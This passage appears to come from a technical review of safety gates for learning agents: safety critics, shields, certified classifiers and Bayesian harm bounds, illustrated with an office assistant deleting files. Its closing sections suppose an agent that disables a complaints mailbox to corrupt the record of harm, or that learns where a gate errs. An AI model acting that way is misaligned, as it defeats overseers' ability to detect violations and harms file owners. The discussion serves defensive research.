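Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), first trains the agent and a safety critic on an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. The agent then learns the real task with the critic as a gate. The policy proposes several actions, the gate removes those that score above the threshold ε, and the agent samples from the rest in proportion to the probabilities the policy assigns them. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest score.

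The safety argument proceeds step by step. The agent starts in a safe state where at least one action scores below ε, and the mask allows only such actions. Since the score covers everything that will follow under the masked policy, choosing one of them keeps the discounted probability of failure below ε. The same reasoning applies at the next state. If the critic were exact and γ were 1, the first action's score would include the risk of the whole job, so the mask would do more than cap each action's immediate risk.

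The argument rests on strong assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues say they make only for the analysis, not in the experiments. The critic must be exact, and practice must have covered every state and action that comes up in the real task. Any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with probability above ε. Every safe state must have an action that can lead to another safe state.

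The last assumption excludes the car a metre from the wall, since no action there leads to a safe state. But it is weaker than the argument requires, because it only calls for an action with some chance of reaching a safe state. A robot that falls 99% of the time whatever it does meets that condition, yet with a threshold of 0.1 the mask may block every action. The argument requires an action below the threshold in every state the agent reaches, and whether one exists depends on the robot and the terrain.

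The experiments were all simulated. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two pits of lava, the agent fell in 1% of the time while learning. With a threshold of 0.05 it walked round the pits, and with 0.2 it took the direct route between them. A four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often when it used the same algorithm without a critic. A robot hand learning to turn a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method tested, but an agent without a critic ended up better at turning it.

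### Handing over to a recovery policy

SQRL chooses only among actions the task policy proposes, and all of them may be unsafe. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy only to maximize reward, but they also train a separate recovery policy to choose actions with the lowest possible safety score, regardless of the task. When the task policy proposes an action that scores above the threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

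The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recordings of violations that people caused on purpose, for instance by driving the robot at the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm pulls one block out from among others, the recordings contained 20,000 steps, 363 of them violations. A thousand steps were enough for good performance, but performance was much worse with fewer.

The handover creates a problem for learning. Suppose the task policy proposes "left", the recovery policy goes right, and the robot ends up further from its goal. If the task policy learns from this as an example of going right, it learns nothing about what happens when it proposes "left" and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the step in the task policy's training data, pairing the proposed action, "left", with the outcome that followed. Without the relabelling, the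 task policy rarely completed the task. The critic's data keep the action the robot took, because the critic has to learn what real actions lead to.

Thananjeyan and colleagues report that their method trades off successes against violations 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times better on a surgical robot steering around obstacles. They measure this as (successes + 1) / (violations + 1), which is questionable for a hard constraint because enough successes can offset many violations. A run with 1,000 successes and 100 violations scores 9.9, while a run with 8 successes and no violations scores 9. They also report the two counts separately, and these show few violations in most tasks. In the tasks where another method was safer, theirs succeeded more often.

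In the block-pulling task, the recovery policy was already in control in more than 95% of violations, so the critic had raised an alarm but the recovery policy had failed. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation happened, so the critic had missed every one. These two kinds of failure need different fixes, but they are hard to separate, because a violation that follows a late alarm counts as a failure of the recovery policy. The paper suggests calling a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn, which helps only if the alarm comes early enough for a person to act.

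### Overestimating the risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, start from the fact that a critic's scores for unfamiliar actions may be far too low. They add a term to the training objective:

α × (average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the policy's own actions).

Training minimises the objective, so this term lowers the scores of actions in the data and raises the scores of actions the policy now favours. The two effects cancel where those actions coincide. If the recordings contain only gentle turns and the policy starts proposing sharp ones, the sharp turns score higher than the evidence alone would justify. The weight α controls how much higher. Two milder methods follow the same idea. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher score, and Ju and colleagues rely on the most pessimistic predictions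 in an ensemble.

The gate draws up to 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest score, whether or not it passes the threshold. The threshold itself moves with recent experience. If χ is the permitted failure rate and V the rate in the last round of training, then

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V).

With γ = 0.99, a permitted rate of 3% and a recent rate of 2%, ε is 0.0001. If the recent rate rises above 3%, ε is negative, no action passes, and the agent can only take the least risky action it finds.

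Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate after each update stays below χ plus three corrections. The first accounts for sampling error, the second lowers the bound to account for the exaggeration, and the third grows with how much the policy may change in one update. The third is divided by (1 − γ)², which multiplies it by 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The bound is then above 1, and so guarantees nothing, unless the policy hardly changes or the exaggeration is large enough to cancel this term.

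In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier safe methods, with similar or better task performance. Failures still happened when the permitted rate was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training, and note that an agent that learns about failure only by failing must fail a few times. Stricter limits also made the agent learn the task more slowly, because overestimating risk blocks harmless actions too.

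### One critic, one policy

The a′ in the recursion comes from a particular policy, so the score estimates the risk under that policy. Driving onto a mountain road may carry a 1% risk for a careful driver and a 30% risk for one who speeds. A critic trained on the careful driver therefore underestimates the risk for the speeding driver.

A safety critic can overestimate or underestimate risk. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that a critic trained on all of the agent's past behaviour is too pessimistic, because the early data include violations that followed sensible actions only because the agent was still unskilled. They instead train the critic on the behaviour of the gated policy. But that policy keeps changing as the agent learns the real task, so the critic's predictions may become outdated.

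One solution is to have the critics evaluate a policy that doesn't change. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) train a safety policy in simulation, freeze it, and use its critics to predict whether it could still rescue the agent. The prediction doesn't depend on how risky the task policy's actions are, because the safety policy will take over before the danger becomes too great. The agent's safety then depends on the safety policy being as capable as its critics predict.

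They tested this on a moving cart that balances a pole and on a simulated drone. Both can get into states from which no action can save them, and doing nothing is also a mistake. For the cart, they trained four safety policies that differed only in their random seed, and used each for three runs of 500,000 steps. There were no mistakes in any of the three runs with one policy, but more than 25 with the worst. In the drone task, the worst run had 7 mistakes and some had none.

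The same method produced all four policies, so a developer who tried only the best one would have concluded that the method made no mistakes. At the settings Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues chose for the cart, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. Shortly before a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly with one another, which suggests that training had rarely covered those states. The researchers propose using that disagreement to trigger an earlier switch.

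Switching to the safety policy earlier can leave an agent reaching fewer of its goals. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' gate for the cart estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to regain balance. When the gate switched at 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals. When it waited until 70 steps and handed back control as soon as the estimate fell below 70, the cart made far more mistakes. The best compromise was to take over at 70 and hand back at 30, which let the cart reach about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent with no gate. For the drone, a gap between the two thresholds made things worse, so the researchers had no single rule that developers could use on different machines.

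### How errors spread

A critic learns from targets computed partly from its own estimates. If a road passes through points A, B and C, with a certain crash one step after C, the correct scores with γ = 0.9 are 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9. But if the training data contain few crashes after C, the critic might score C at only 0.2. The target for B is then 0.18 and the target for A is 0.16, and a gate with a threshold of 0.2 lets the agent through all three. A classifier trained on what happened after A and B would not have this problem, because its labels for them would not depend on its estimate for C.

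Neural networks are prone to such errors near the point of no return. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that the true time needed to reach safety jumps from a finite number to infinity at that point. A network's output changes smoothly, so it tends to carry low risk scores over into states from which the agent can no longer reach safety. The researchers found that it helped, at least for the cart, to add critics that predict how close the agent will come to the limit, because that distance does change smoothly.

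The critic's input also matters. Ju and colleagues compare a critic that scores states with one that scores a state and an action together. The state critic needs a model of the robot to predict which state each action leads to, and if the model is wrong, the gate may push an action in the wrong direction. The state-action critic learns the effect of actions from recorded steps, and in their tests it worked better when conditions changed. They also combine it with a correction formula much like Dalal's, but make the correction smaller when the ensemble's predictions disagree. Kahn and colleagues' method instead becomes more cautious in that case. Relaxing the gate where the critic is least sure is hard to justify for a hard constraint, although a large correction based on an unreliable critic could also do harm.

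A safety critic can also learn from recorded outcomes instead of targets it generates itself. Li and colleagues do this in a method that trains robots to reach goals using records of the places they reached earlier. The established version uses only the part of each run before a failure and gives a run that ended in a fall after ten steps as much weight as a long one, so a robot may learn to dash to its goal and fall over. Li and colleagues add a small network trained only on whether each run ended in failure. For each recorded action, the training procedure picks a random stretch of the future, and the network learns to predict whether the robot was still upright at the end of it. The method then adds the logarithm of that prediction to the action's score.

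Average survival time rose in all twelve simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid robot spent 266 of 1,000 steps at its goal instead of 22. The robot still fell often, and in a test of the same task with smaller networks it lasted 413 steps on average. The method in effect applies a well-measured penalty for falling, since the robot loses only the time it would have spent at the goal. It was not designed to enforce a hard constraint. Li and colleagues also count a run that reaches the time limit as a survival even when the random stretch continues past the limit, which makes the predictions somewhat too optimistic.

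A gate can also adjust to the critic's errors as they appear. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares each predicted safety score with the one that follows, and makes the gate stricter when the predictions prove too optimistic. The paper proves that the share of steps with such an error settles at or below a level chosen in advance. A level of 1% still allows a hundred errors in 10,000 steps, and any of them could happen when an error is most dangerous. An error need not lead to a violation, since the agent may still be able to recover.

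### Blocked actions leave no labels

When a gate blocks an action, nobody finds out whether that action would have violated a constraint. In *Recovery RL* and in the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the critic's training data contain only the actions that the agent carried out. This is the **selective-labels problem**, in which a predictor's decisions determine which cases it can learn from.

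Suppose the office assistant proposes 1,000 deletions. The gate blocks 100, and 9 of the 900 it allows lack the owner's consent. If all 100 blocked deletions also lacked consent, the gate caught 100 of 109 violations, or 92%. If none of them did, it caught none of the 9 violations, and every block was a false alarm. The log of completed deletions is the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether the gate works.

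The missing labels also distort what the gate learns. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the gate starts with ten recorded deletions of each type of file. Two of the ten deletions of files left by former employees lacked consent, so the predictor gives this type a score of 0.2, although the true rate is 0.05 and the two violations were bad luck. Because the gate blocks every later deletion of this type, no new labels arrive, and the score is still 0.2 after a million jobs.

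None of the ten deletions of shared project files lacked consent, although the true rate is 0.2. At that rate, ten deletions include no violations about one time in nine. The predictor gives these files a score near zero, so the gate allows the deletions. If every fifth deletion from then on lacks consent, the third violation raises the estimate to 3 in 25, or 0.12, and the gate begins to block. By then three owners have lost files they wanted to keep. Violations like these correct the gate's underestimates, but it has no way to correct its overestimates.

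A conservative critic makes the second kind of error more persistent. It raises the risk scores of actions that are missing from the data, and the gate then blocks those actions, so they stay missing. Srinivasan and colleagues counter this during practice by choosing actions that score just below the threshold, where a label is most informative. This is possible because failures in practice are tolerable. Ju and colleagues keep a separate store of unsafe examples so that the critic's predictions about known dangers don't degrade as violations become rare. The store preserves existing labels but adds none for newly blocked actions.

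A developer could get the missing labels by letting a random few of the blocked actions run, but under a hard constraint this would mean allowing violations on purpose. When the violation is a crash, the only safe substitute is to run the action in a simulator or a copy of the system, and the label is then only as reliable as the simulator or copy. Labels are easier to get when the constraint is about consent, because the owner of a file can say whether they would have agreed to a deletion that was blocked. A gate that prompts the owner after each block can therefore collect labels without losing any files.

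## From an estimate to a guarantee: shields, tested classifiers and Bayesian bounds

Owners' answers show how often a gate was right about past deletions. Trusting it with the next one requires a further argument, because that deletion may come from another company or from an agent that has learned where the gate is weak. Researchers have tried three approaches: computing the allowed actions from a model of the environment, measuring the predictor's errors on labelled cases, and looking for the most dangerous explanation of the data that is still plausible.

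None of these methods can yield an error-free gate for every constraint. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can write any text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. An algorithm can decide whether a command names a file outside a given folder, but none can decide, for every script an assistant might write, whether running it will ever delete a file. A guard that blocks every script that would delete a file must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones. The proof doesn't show how often a guard will err in practice, so a guarantee that holds with some probability, or under stated assumptions, is still possible.

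### Computing the allowed actions from a model

Engineers compute a **shield** from an explicit model of the environment and a formal statement of the constraint. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method with a drone that delivers packages among buildings on a grid. A south-west wind may blow the drone into a cell it wasn't heading for. To get an absolute guarantee, they ignore how likely each gust is and treat the wind as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome.

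The shield finds the dangerous cells with the kind of backward search that Xiong and colleagues use, starting from the cells that contain a building. One cell near a building is added early because flying north and flying east from it can both end in the building. From any cell outside the dangerous set, the drone has at least one action that keeps it outside the set, whatever the wind does, and the shield allows all such actions and blocks the rest.

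A shield could handle the office assistant's recycle bin by treating the owner as it treats the wind. In the model, a file in the bin would be destroyed after thirty days, one particular account could restore it until then, and an owner who had not agreed could object at any time. The shield would let the assistant move a file to the bin, because the assistant could still restore it. It would not let the assistant close that account while the file was there, and on the last day it would make the assistant restore the file unless the owner had agreed. But the model only has a variable for "the owner has agreed", and something else has to read the owner's messages and set it. Könighofer and colleagues similarly point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that the camera system recognises an obstacle.

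A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Replacement is easier to add to an existing agent but can confuse its learning. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues credited the outcome to the action the agent had proposed. Which action to credit probably depends on whether the agent needs to learn what its proposals lead to with the shield in place.

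Absolute safety is often out of reach. If sensors sometimes fail, and the model treats every sensor as if it might fail at the worst moment, there may be no safe action left. A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities instead. Let m_k(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within k steps, starting from state s. It is 1 if s is itself a violation. Otherwise m_0(s) = 0, and

m_k(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) m_(k−1)(s′).

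The sum is the average risk over the states that action a might lead to, and the minimum picks the safest action. The shield allows an action if the risk over the h steps after it is at most ε. The horizon h has to be finite because small risks add up. It might be the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

This recursion resembles the safety critic's, but it calculates the risk for an agent that acts as safely as possible from the next step on, whereas the critic's calculates it for an agent that keeps to its own policy. The shield's risk estimate can therefore be too low even when the model is perfect. In an example from the review, an agent makes four moves, each either safe or with a 10% chance of disaster, and the limit is a 10% chance of disaster over all four. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still take only safe actions afterwards.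 An agent that takes the risky action four times has a 34% chance of disaster. A rule that counts the risks already taken would prevent this, as a risk budget does, but Könighofer and colleagues consider such rules overly conservative and hard to compute.

They tested both kinds of shield in simulation. In one test, a second drone tried to collide with the learning drone. With an absolute shield, the learning drone had no collisions during training and learned its route in a fraction of the time an unshielded drone needed, because the shield already handled the hardest part of the task. In the other test, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes. With ε = 0, the drone flew the long way round a building and earned less reward. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther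 from the walls, and earned more reward than a drone with no shield.

All of these guarantees are about the model, so if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. The computation must also cover every state that matters. The best methods handle billions of states, which is enough for many grids, but a shared drive with forty files, each of which can be present, in the bin or gone, has about 10^19 states. Designers can shrink a model by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Partial observation is harder to handle, because finding the best policy may then be impossible for any algorithm, and designers have to settle for a shield that also blocks some safe actions.

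### A shield that learns its model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) remove the need for a complete model. Their system learns from its own experience how the machine moves. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to data and gives a margin of error that widens where data are scarce.

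The designer must supply a simple backup controller and an invariant set, which is a region of states that the backup controller never leaves once inside. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup controller then took over for N steps. Each prediction is a cloud of possible states, and the shield draws an ellipsoid around most of it. If every ellipsoid stays within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the agent may act. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

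Each check has a tolerance ε_t, the maximum permitted chance that the recovery would fail. The chance of any violation over the whole run is then at most the sum of the tolerances, by the same inequality that justifies a risk budget. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a tolerance of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps guarantees at least a 90% chance of no violation. If the tolerances shrink fast enough, their sum stays finite even for a run that never ends. Very small tolerances take no extra computing, because the shield calculates the probability from a formula. Checking an action by simulation would take about 46,000 runs without a failure to establish a tolerance of 0.0001 with 99% confidence.

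The formula is reliable only if the machine responds smoothly to its controls, the Gaussian process has accurate margins of error, and the clouds are close to the bell-shaped normal distribution. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the clouds were roughly normal in most of their tasks, but a tolerance of 0.0001 depends on the far edge of the distribution, where there is hardly any data to check this. The guarantee also applies only once the model is accurate enough, and some violations occurred early in training.

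By the end of training, their agent was safe in every test on all ten tasks, averaged over five runs. The amount of reward it gave up varied by task. On a task where a cart has to balance a pole while moving at a set speed, the shielded agent scored 31, whereas a method that only penalises violations scored 171 and was safe 81% of the time. On one obstacle course, the penalty method scored 34 to the shielded agent's 23 but violated the constraint every time. The hopping robot was always safe and collected the full reward for staying upright, but the shield overrode the agent at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends critically on the backup controller and on the size of the invariant set.

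For consent, the backup action is easy to find, since the assistant can always leave a file alone. Predicting consent is harder, because owners' wishes don't vary smoothly as a system's response to a control can. Two files with nearly identical names can have owners who feel quite differently about them.

### Certifying an error rate on labelled cases

Where no usable model exists, a developer can still put an upper limit on the predictor's true error rate by testing the finished predictor on labelled cases set aside for that purpose. As with the blocker in Pong, if the predictor catches all 60 violations in the test, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 5%.

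The calculation fails if the developer uses the same cases to choose the predictor. Suppose there are 100 candidate gates, each of which independently misses 5% of violations. Each has a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 violations, so the chance that at least one does is 99%. A developer who picks a gate with a perfect record will then believe that its miss rate is below 5%, although no candidate is that good. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that an algorithm that considers only solutions that appear safe, given the data, can still return an unsafe one with high probability. The paper instead proposes constraining the whole procedure so that whatever the algorithm returns is safe with high probability.

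*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this to language models. It uses one part of the data to choose a candidate model and the rest to test it. If the upper bound on the candidate's harmfulness is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". A developer who then tries new candidates on the same test data until one passes has the same problem as with the 100 gates, because an unsafe candidate can pass by chance.

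When violations are rare, keeping test data out of training means losing scarce examples. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the test data influence training and corrects for it afterwards. One model proposes outputs, and a second, the safety classifier, labels the case as harmful or harmless. An optimisation step then picks the best action whose probability of breaking the constraint is below a limit set by the user.

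They don't take the classifier's verdict at face value. From the labelled cases, which they call internal test data, they count how often it says "harmless" when the truth is harmful and when it is not. Bayes' rule combines these rates with the share of violations in use. Suppose the classifier passes 50 of 1,000 test violations and 990 of 1,000 harmless cases, and one proposed deletion in ten lacks consent. The probability that a deletion it passes is a violation is

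(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.0056.

**Conservative testing** corrects for the leak of test cases into training, which makes a classifier do better on those cases than on new ones. Kim and colleagues draw a ball of radius ξ around each of the classifier's raw outputs to check how the verdict could change if the output were slightly different. For an upper bound on the miss rate, they count a violation as missed if any point in the ball would give the verdict "harmless". For lower bounds, they count a case as passed only if every point in the ball would pass.

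Suppose 30 of the violations that the classifier caught were near the boundary, and so were 10 of the 50 that it passed and 20 of the 990 harmless cases that it passed. The miss rate is then between 4% and 8%, and the classifier passes at least 97% of harmless cases. Putting the high figure on top and the low ones underneath gives

(0.1 × 0.08) / (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.97) = 0.0091.

With a limit of 0.01 the deletion goes ahead, and with a limit of 0.005 it doesn't.

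Kim and colleagues prove that the true rates lie between their bounds if ξ is large enough. The required size depends on how sharply the classifier's output can change between similar inputs and on how well the test cases cover the inputs in use. More test data allow a smaller radius, which tightens the bound, so the system blocks less. The paper reports outcomes up to 140 times safer than earlier methods at similar performance in a reinforcement learning task, up to 28 times safer in production planning and up to 3 times safer in text generation.

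The proof requires the test data to be close to the cases in use. The ball around each test case covers new inputs that resemble it, but no modest radius covers inputs that resemble none of the test cases. Suppose the labels come from a company where people write "fine to delete", and the assistant moves to one where people show reluctance by not replying. If the miss rate there is 40%, the probability of a violation is 0.043, almost five times the certified bound, and the calculation would not show this. The user also supplies the share of violations, which is one in ten here. An agent that searches for the gate's misses changes both the miss rate and the share of violations.

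Certified rates can also be inputs to a formal rule. Suppose a deletion is a violation if the file belongs to someone else and that person has not agreed, and the assistant gives each condition a probability of 0.1. If the two are independent, the probability of a violation is 0.01. If the assistant is wrong about both in the same cases, perhaps because it confused two people with the same surname, the probability is 0.1. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes an upper bound that holds however such facts depend on each other. Calculating the exact bound is a hard optimisation problem, so the paper uses a faster approximation that tracks how pairs of facts vary together and still never understates the risk, provided the input probabilities are right.

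### Theories, posteriors and harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) considers how to bound risk when the data may support several theories that disagree about danger. It compares this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. If the committee votes, the correct member may be outvoted. If it acts on the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk, but one alarmist can block every action. The paper's bounds lie between these extremes because they take a pessimistic theory into account only if the evidence leaves it plausible.

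A **theory**, τ, is a complete hypothesis about how the data arise. It gives a probability to every possible series of observations, and to harm in every situation. Harm is a binary event, H = 1, which is the violation event under another name. Before seeing data, the system gives each theory a **prior** probability P(τ). After data D, the **posterior** is

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ),

so a theory gains weight if it gave the data a higher probability than its rivals did. One theory, τ*, is true. The gate needs the probability of harm under τ*, which nobody knows, and the aim is to bound it using quantities that a machine could calculate.

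Suppose the office assistant reads the message "clear out the old stuff" and is deciding whether that includes a colleague's old budget. It has three theories about what people mean by such a message. Under theory A, they mean everything that nobody has opened for a year. Under theory B, they mean the same but forget to mention a few exceptions. Under theory C, they mean only their own files, and half of the other owners would object. After a few months of data, the theories have these weights.

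| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.057, the average prediction. If the threshold is 0.1, a gate that uses the average allows the deletion, although there is a one in ten chance that the true risk is 50%.

### The bound for independent data

Suppose first that the observations are independent and all come from the same source, like past deletions drawn at random from an unchanging archive. If the true theory has a prior above zero, and no two theories make identical predictions, the true theory's posterior tends to 1 as data accumulate. It therefore has the highest posterior from some number of observations N onward.

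Write h(τ) for the probability of harm under theory τ, and let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm, which is C in the table. Two inequalities then give the bound:

P(τ* | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) × h(τ*).

The left-hand inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right-hand one holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing both ends by P(τ* | D) leaves h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the risk under τ̃ is at least the true risk. The gate uses 0.5 and blocks the deletion.

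The bound can fail before N, and nobody knows N. For example, if a fourth theory had a posterior of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.9, the product would be only 0.009, so the gate would still use 0.5 even if that theory were true.

Bengio and colleagues don't give a general rate, but they note that the evidence for the true theory over a rival grows, on average, by a fixed amount per observation. This amount measures how different the two theories' predictions are, and it is tiny when violations are rare. Suppose two theories differ only in whether they predict one violation or two per 1,000 deletions, and the lower figure is true. On average, it takes about 15,000 deletions to increase the odds of the true theory over its rival by a factor of 100.

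The system's list of theories must also include the true one. In the paper's example, a system observes tosses of a fair coin but has only two theories, that the coin favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. Its posterior swings forever between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

### The bound when the data change

An agent's observations are not independent, because they depend on its earlier actions and its behaviour changes as it learns. The posterior probability of the true theory may then never approach 1, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is unlikely to fall very far.

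Let w be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory, so that w rises when the truth loses credibility. Each new observation multiplies w by

(the average probability that the theories gave the observation) / (the probability that the true theory gave it).

Suppose a coin is fair, and the system gives equal weight to that theory and to one on which heads has probability 0.9. The average prediction for heads is 0.7, so heads multiplies w by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and tails multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Since the coin is fair, the average factor is exactly 1. In general, the average factor is at most 1, because weighting each outcome's factor by its probability under the true theory cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the theories' average predictions, which can't exceed 1.

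So w never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The paper compares w to the price of a share that you can't expect to profit from. If the price had more than a δ chance of reaching 1/δ times what you paid, you could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it at that point. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

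It remains to collect all the theories that are still plausible enough to be the true one. Rank them from the highest posterior to the lowest, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α gets in. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays in this **credible set** for good with probability at least 1 − δ, and

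h(τ*) ≤ the highest h(τ) in the credible set.

With α = 0.2, theory B is included because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9, but C is not because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1, so the bound is 0.02. With α = 0.05, C is also included and the bound is 0.5. The rules give different decisions at a threshold of 0.1.

| Rule | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable theory only (α = 1) | 0.001 | allow |
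| Average over all theories | 0.057 | allow |
| Credible set, α = 0.2 | 0.02 | allow |
| Credible set, α = 0.05 | 0.5 | block |
| Largest product (independent-data rule) | 0.5 | block |

At α = 0.2, the credible-set bound is lower than the average, even though it is meant to be more cautious, because it excludes theory C while the average still gives that theory some weight. With a threshold of 0.05, a gate using the average would block the deletion, but one using the credible-set bound would allow it.

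The strength of the guarantee depends on α and the prior. If each theory had a prior of one third, α = 0.2 would require δ to be above 0.6, so the guaranteed probability that the bound holds would be at most 40%. With α = 0.05, that limit rises to 85%, and reaching 99% requires α below about 0.0033. With a million equally likely theories, reaching 99% requires α below one in a hundred million, which is so low that nearly every theory the data haven't flatly contradicted can affect the bound.

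A simpler bound needs no credible set. It divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. At 85% confidence, this gives 0.05/0.05 = 1 for the budget file, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

One advantage of the credible-set bound over adding up tolerances is that the chance δ that it fails covers every step and every possible action together, however long the agent runs. The bound still applies to the risk of each single action, so the risk of the allowed actions accumulates as before.

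### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated bandit, a game with ten levers called arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features earn reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. The actual reward varies around this average. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The limit is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical game, and pulling an arm with that average causes an explosion half the time. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most likely to kill the agent, which imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety.

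Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared the gates with one that has access to the true probability of harm.

With the cheating gate, the agent almost never died at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1 it died often, even though the gate made no errors, because an agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying. With the gate that used the average prediction, the agent never died at low thresholds. At higher thresholds it died often and generally earned less reward than with the cheating gate.

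The credible-set gate's results depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the gate rejected few actions and the agent often died. Up to a point, the agent earned more by taking these risks, but at a threshold of 0.1 it began to die too early to collect much reward. With α near 0, the gate rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little, even at the higher thresholds. With intermediate values of α, the gate did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The gate based on the independent-data bound was about as strict as a credible-set gate with a very low α, although the data in the game are not independent.

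With a prior of 1/1,024, the theory gives no guarantee for any α above about 0.001. In practice, the bound held far more often than the theory requires across all actions, but most of those actions were not very dangerous. For actions with a true risk of 0.5 of killing the agent, the gate with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

### Overcaution, computation and approximation

In the game, a computer can list every theory. Bengio and colleagues set out what is missing for anything larger.

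The Bayesian bounds do not limit overcaution. Some simple theories wrongly predict that harmless actions will cause harm, and no amount of data rules them out because the data never test those predictions. For example, a theory that nobody may delete finance files during an audit predicts the same log as its rivals until someone deletes one, and the gate blocks any such deletion. The paper suggests having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, so that the agent can learn that such actions are safe without trying them.

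The computation is also infeasible. A theory that explained all of an office's data would be too large to write down, let alone compare with millions of others for every action. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posteriors, and searching for partial theories, much as a cautious person imagines what could go wrong. Finding the credible set is much harder than estimating the posteriors, because the system must find the theories that predict harm and are barely plausible enough to be included.

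If a network estimates the posteriors, the bound is no longer guaranteed, because the proof covers only exact posteriors. For example, if the network gives theory C a posterior of 0.04 instead of 0.1, then with α = 0.05, C drops out of the credible set, the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.02, and the gate allows the deletion. Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct for such errors and how to keep the agent from learning to find them.

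### Tampering with the record of harm

The system learns about harm from a record that an agent may be able to alter. Suppose the assistant's developers log a violation whenever an owner complains. Two theories fit the log equally well: the correct one, that a violation is a deletion without consent, and another, that a violation is a deletion followed by a complaint in the log. As long as every wronged owner complains and the log works, the theories make the same predictions, so more data never changes the ratio of their posteriors.

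The two theories disagree about an action that deletes a colleague's files and also shuts down the complaints mailbox. The theory about consent classes it as a violation, while the theory about complaints classes it as harmless. If the action goes ahead, the log stays empty, as the complaints theory predicted, even though that theory is wrong. If the consent theory gave an empty log a probability of 0.01, its odds against the complaints theory fall by a factor of 100 after this one event, and the system learns from the log that such actions are safe.

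The credible set offers some protection. With a small enough α, it very probably contains both theories as long as the log has worked, and the gate uses the one that predicts the higher probability of harm. If tampering with the log also counts as harm under the theory about consent, the gate can block the first attempt. It must block that attempt, because after a successful one the evidence will favor the wrong theory. This is a good reason to prefer a set of theories to a single best guess, though it helps only if a theory in the set counts the tampering as harm.

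### The predictor that LawZero proposed in 2026

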